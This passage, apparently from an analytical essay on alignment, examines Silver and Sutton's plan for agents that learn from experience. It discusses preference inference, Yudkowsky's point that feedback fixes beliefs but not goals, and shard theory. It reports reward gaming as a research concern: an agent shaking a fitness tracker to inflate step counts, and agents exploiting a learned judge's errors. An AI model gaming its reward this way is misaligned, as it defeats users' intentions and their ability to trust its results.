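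To choose between explanations, an observer needs an assumption about how people's choices relate to what they want. The observer might assume that people usually pick what they prefer but make random mistakes, as Christiano and colleagues did when they trained reward models on comparisons. Or the observer might assume that regret is evidence of a mistake. If the woman said she was glad to have had tea, the observer could rule out the second explanation, but only by assuming that she meant what she said and that people's statements about what they want are usually true.

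People seldom notice the assumptions they make when they infer what others want from how they behave. Someone who sees a stranger run for a bus assumes the stranger wants to catch it. People have similar minds, and they tend to agree about what others want in ordinary cases. Armstrong and Mindermann's result leaves open the possibility of inferring preferences, but it shows that the assumptions have to come from somewhere other than the behaviour and a bias towards simple explanations.

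The main assumption in Silver and Sutton's plan is that a user's reported satisfaction shows what the user wants. Measurements cannot replace these reports. A heart rate monitor could show that a man's resting pulse had fallen by six beats a minute, but not whether he thought this was worth getting up at five every morning. Asking him a single question could tell the system a great deal, if it knew how far to trust his answer.

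### Wrong beliefs and wrong goals

Silver and Sutton have a good argument for learning from the world when the aim is to discover facts. They argue that a system that learned only from human thought would repeat what people already believe. A system trained to think like people 5,000 years ago, for example, might have explained physical events by the actions of spirits, and only experiments and observations could have moved it beyond those ideas.

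Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that feedback from the world corrects an agent's beliefs but not its goals. If an agent wrongly believes that a bridge can hold ten tonnes, it may discover the error when the bridge collapses. If an agent wants to maximise step counts, no reading from the tracker will show that it should have wanted something else, and more experience will make it better at increasing them. In his view, capable agents will therefore tend towards the same true beliefs but could have any of a vast range of goals.

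AlphaGo Zero's training had the same asymmetry. The results of its games corrected the network's predictions, but nothing corrected the scoring, so if a programmer had accidentally reversed the scoring, the program would have learned to lose very effectively.

The two-level plan narrows the problem. Once the upper level aims for the user's satisfaction, the weight on step counts is no longer a final goal. It works like a belief about what will satisfy this user, and the user's complaints can show that it is wrong. Experience can then correct many errors in the reward, but not an error in how the system measures satisfaction, because the upper level has nothing else to check that measure against.

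One reply to Yudkowsky is that people acquire their values through experience. Nobody is born wanting to become a nurse or protect a local forest. In *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), Quintin Pope and Alex Turner argue that genes can specify only fairly simple rewards, because they have no direct access to concepts a child has yet to learn. In their account, more complex values form as the child learns what leads to those rewards. If this is right, an agent can acquire a value that its reward does not describe.

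This is a serious argument against the idea that designers must write down everything people care about. But humans start with a particular reward function, shaped by evolution. Byrnes says that parents and friends are part of a child's training environment, just as the hired Go players would be part of AlphaZero's, and that the difference lies in what the learner finds rewarding. Children tend to enjoy approval and companionship, whereas AlphaZero receives reward only for winning. He adds that attempts to teach empathy to people who lack these drives have sometimes only made them better at faking it, though his source is a popular book rather than a controlled study.

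Silver and Sutton mention that a dog learns entirely from experience, with people as part of that experience. Dogs often learn to please their owners, but thousands of years of breeding have made human attention rewarding to them. Human and animal learning therefore shows that experience can produce good values from the right starting rewards, but not which rewards an engineer should choose.

The other reply is that training on human text already gives language models a great deal of information about what people value, and also shapes how they act. Byrnes accepts this and explains that such training turns observation directly into behaviour, without any reward for imitating people. If the next letter in a text is "a", training makes the model more likely to produce "a" in the same place. A reinforcement learning agent that watches someone act does not automatically become more likely to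 act that way. Byrnes therefore treats the apparent kindness of today's language models as some evidence that they are kind, but with reservations about unusual situations and the growing role of reinforcement learning in their training.

A language model could also improve Silver and Sutton's plan by serving as the network that sets the reward. Given the request "improve my fitness" and a record of what the agent did, it would probably recognise that shaking a tracker is not exercise. Byrnes's objection that designers must write rewards in source code, not ordinary language, is weaker against this version. He replies that the agent would still game a learned reward, but in different ways. The experiments on over-optimisation support him, because agents trained heavily against a learned judge tend to find its mistakes. Users would still need to check the results, and to check more often as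 the agent found new ways to earn reward.

Ineffable's superlearner, as Huang and Lin describe it, would not have this head start. It would learn without pretraining or imitation, so only its rewards and the world its designers built for it could lead it to take account of what people want.
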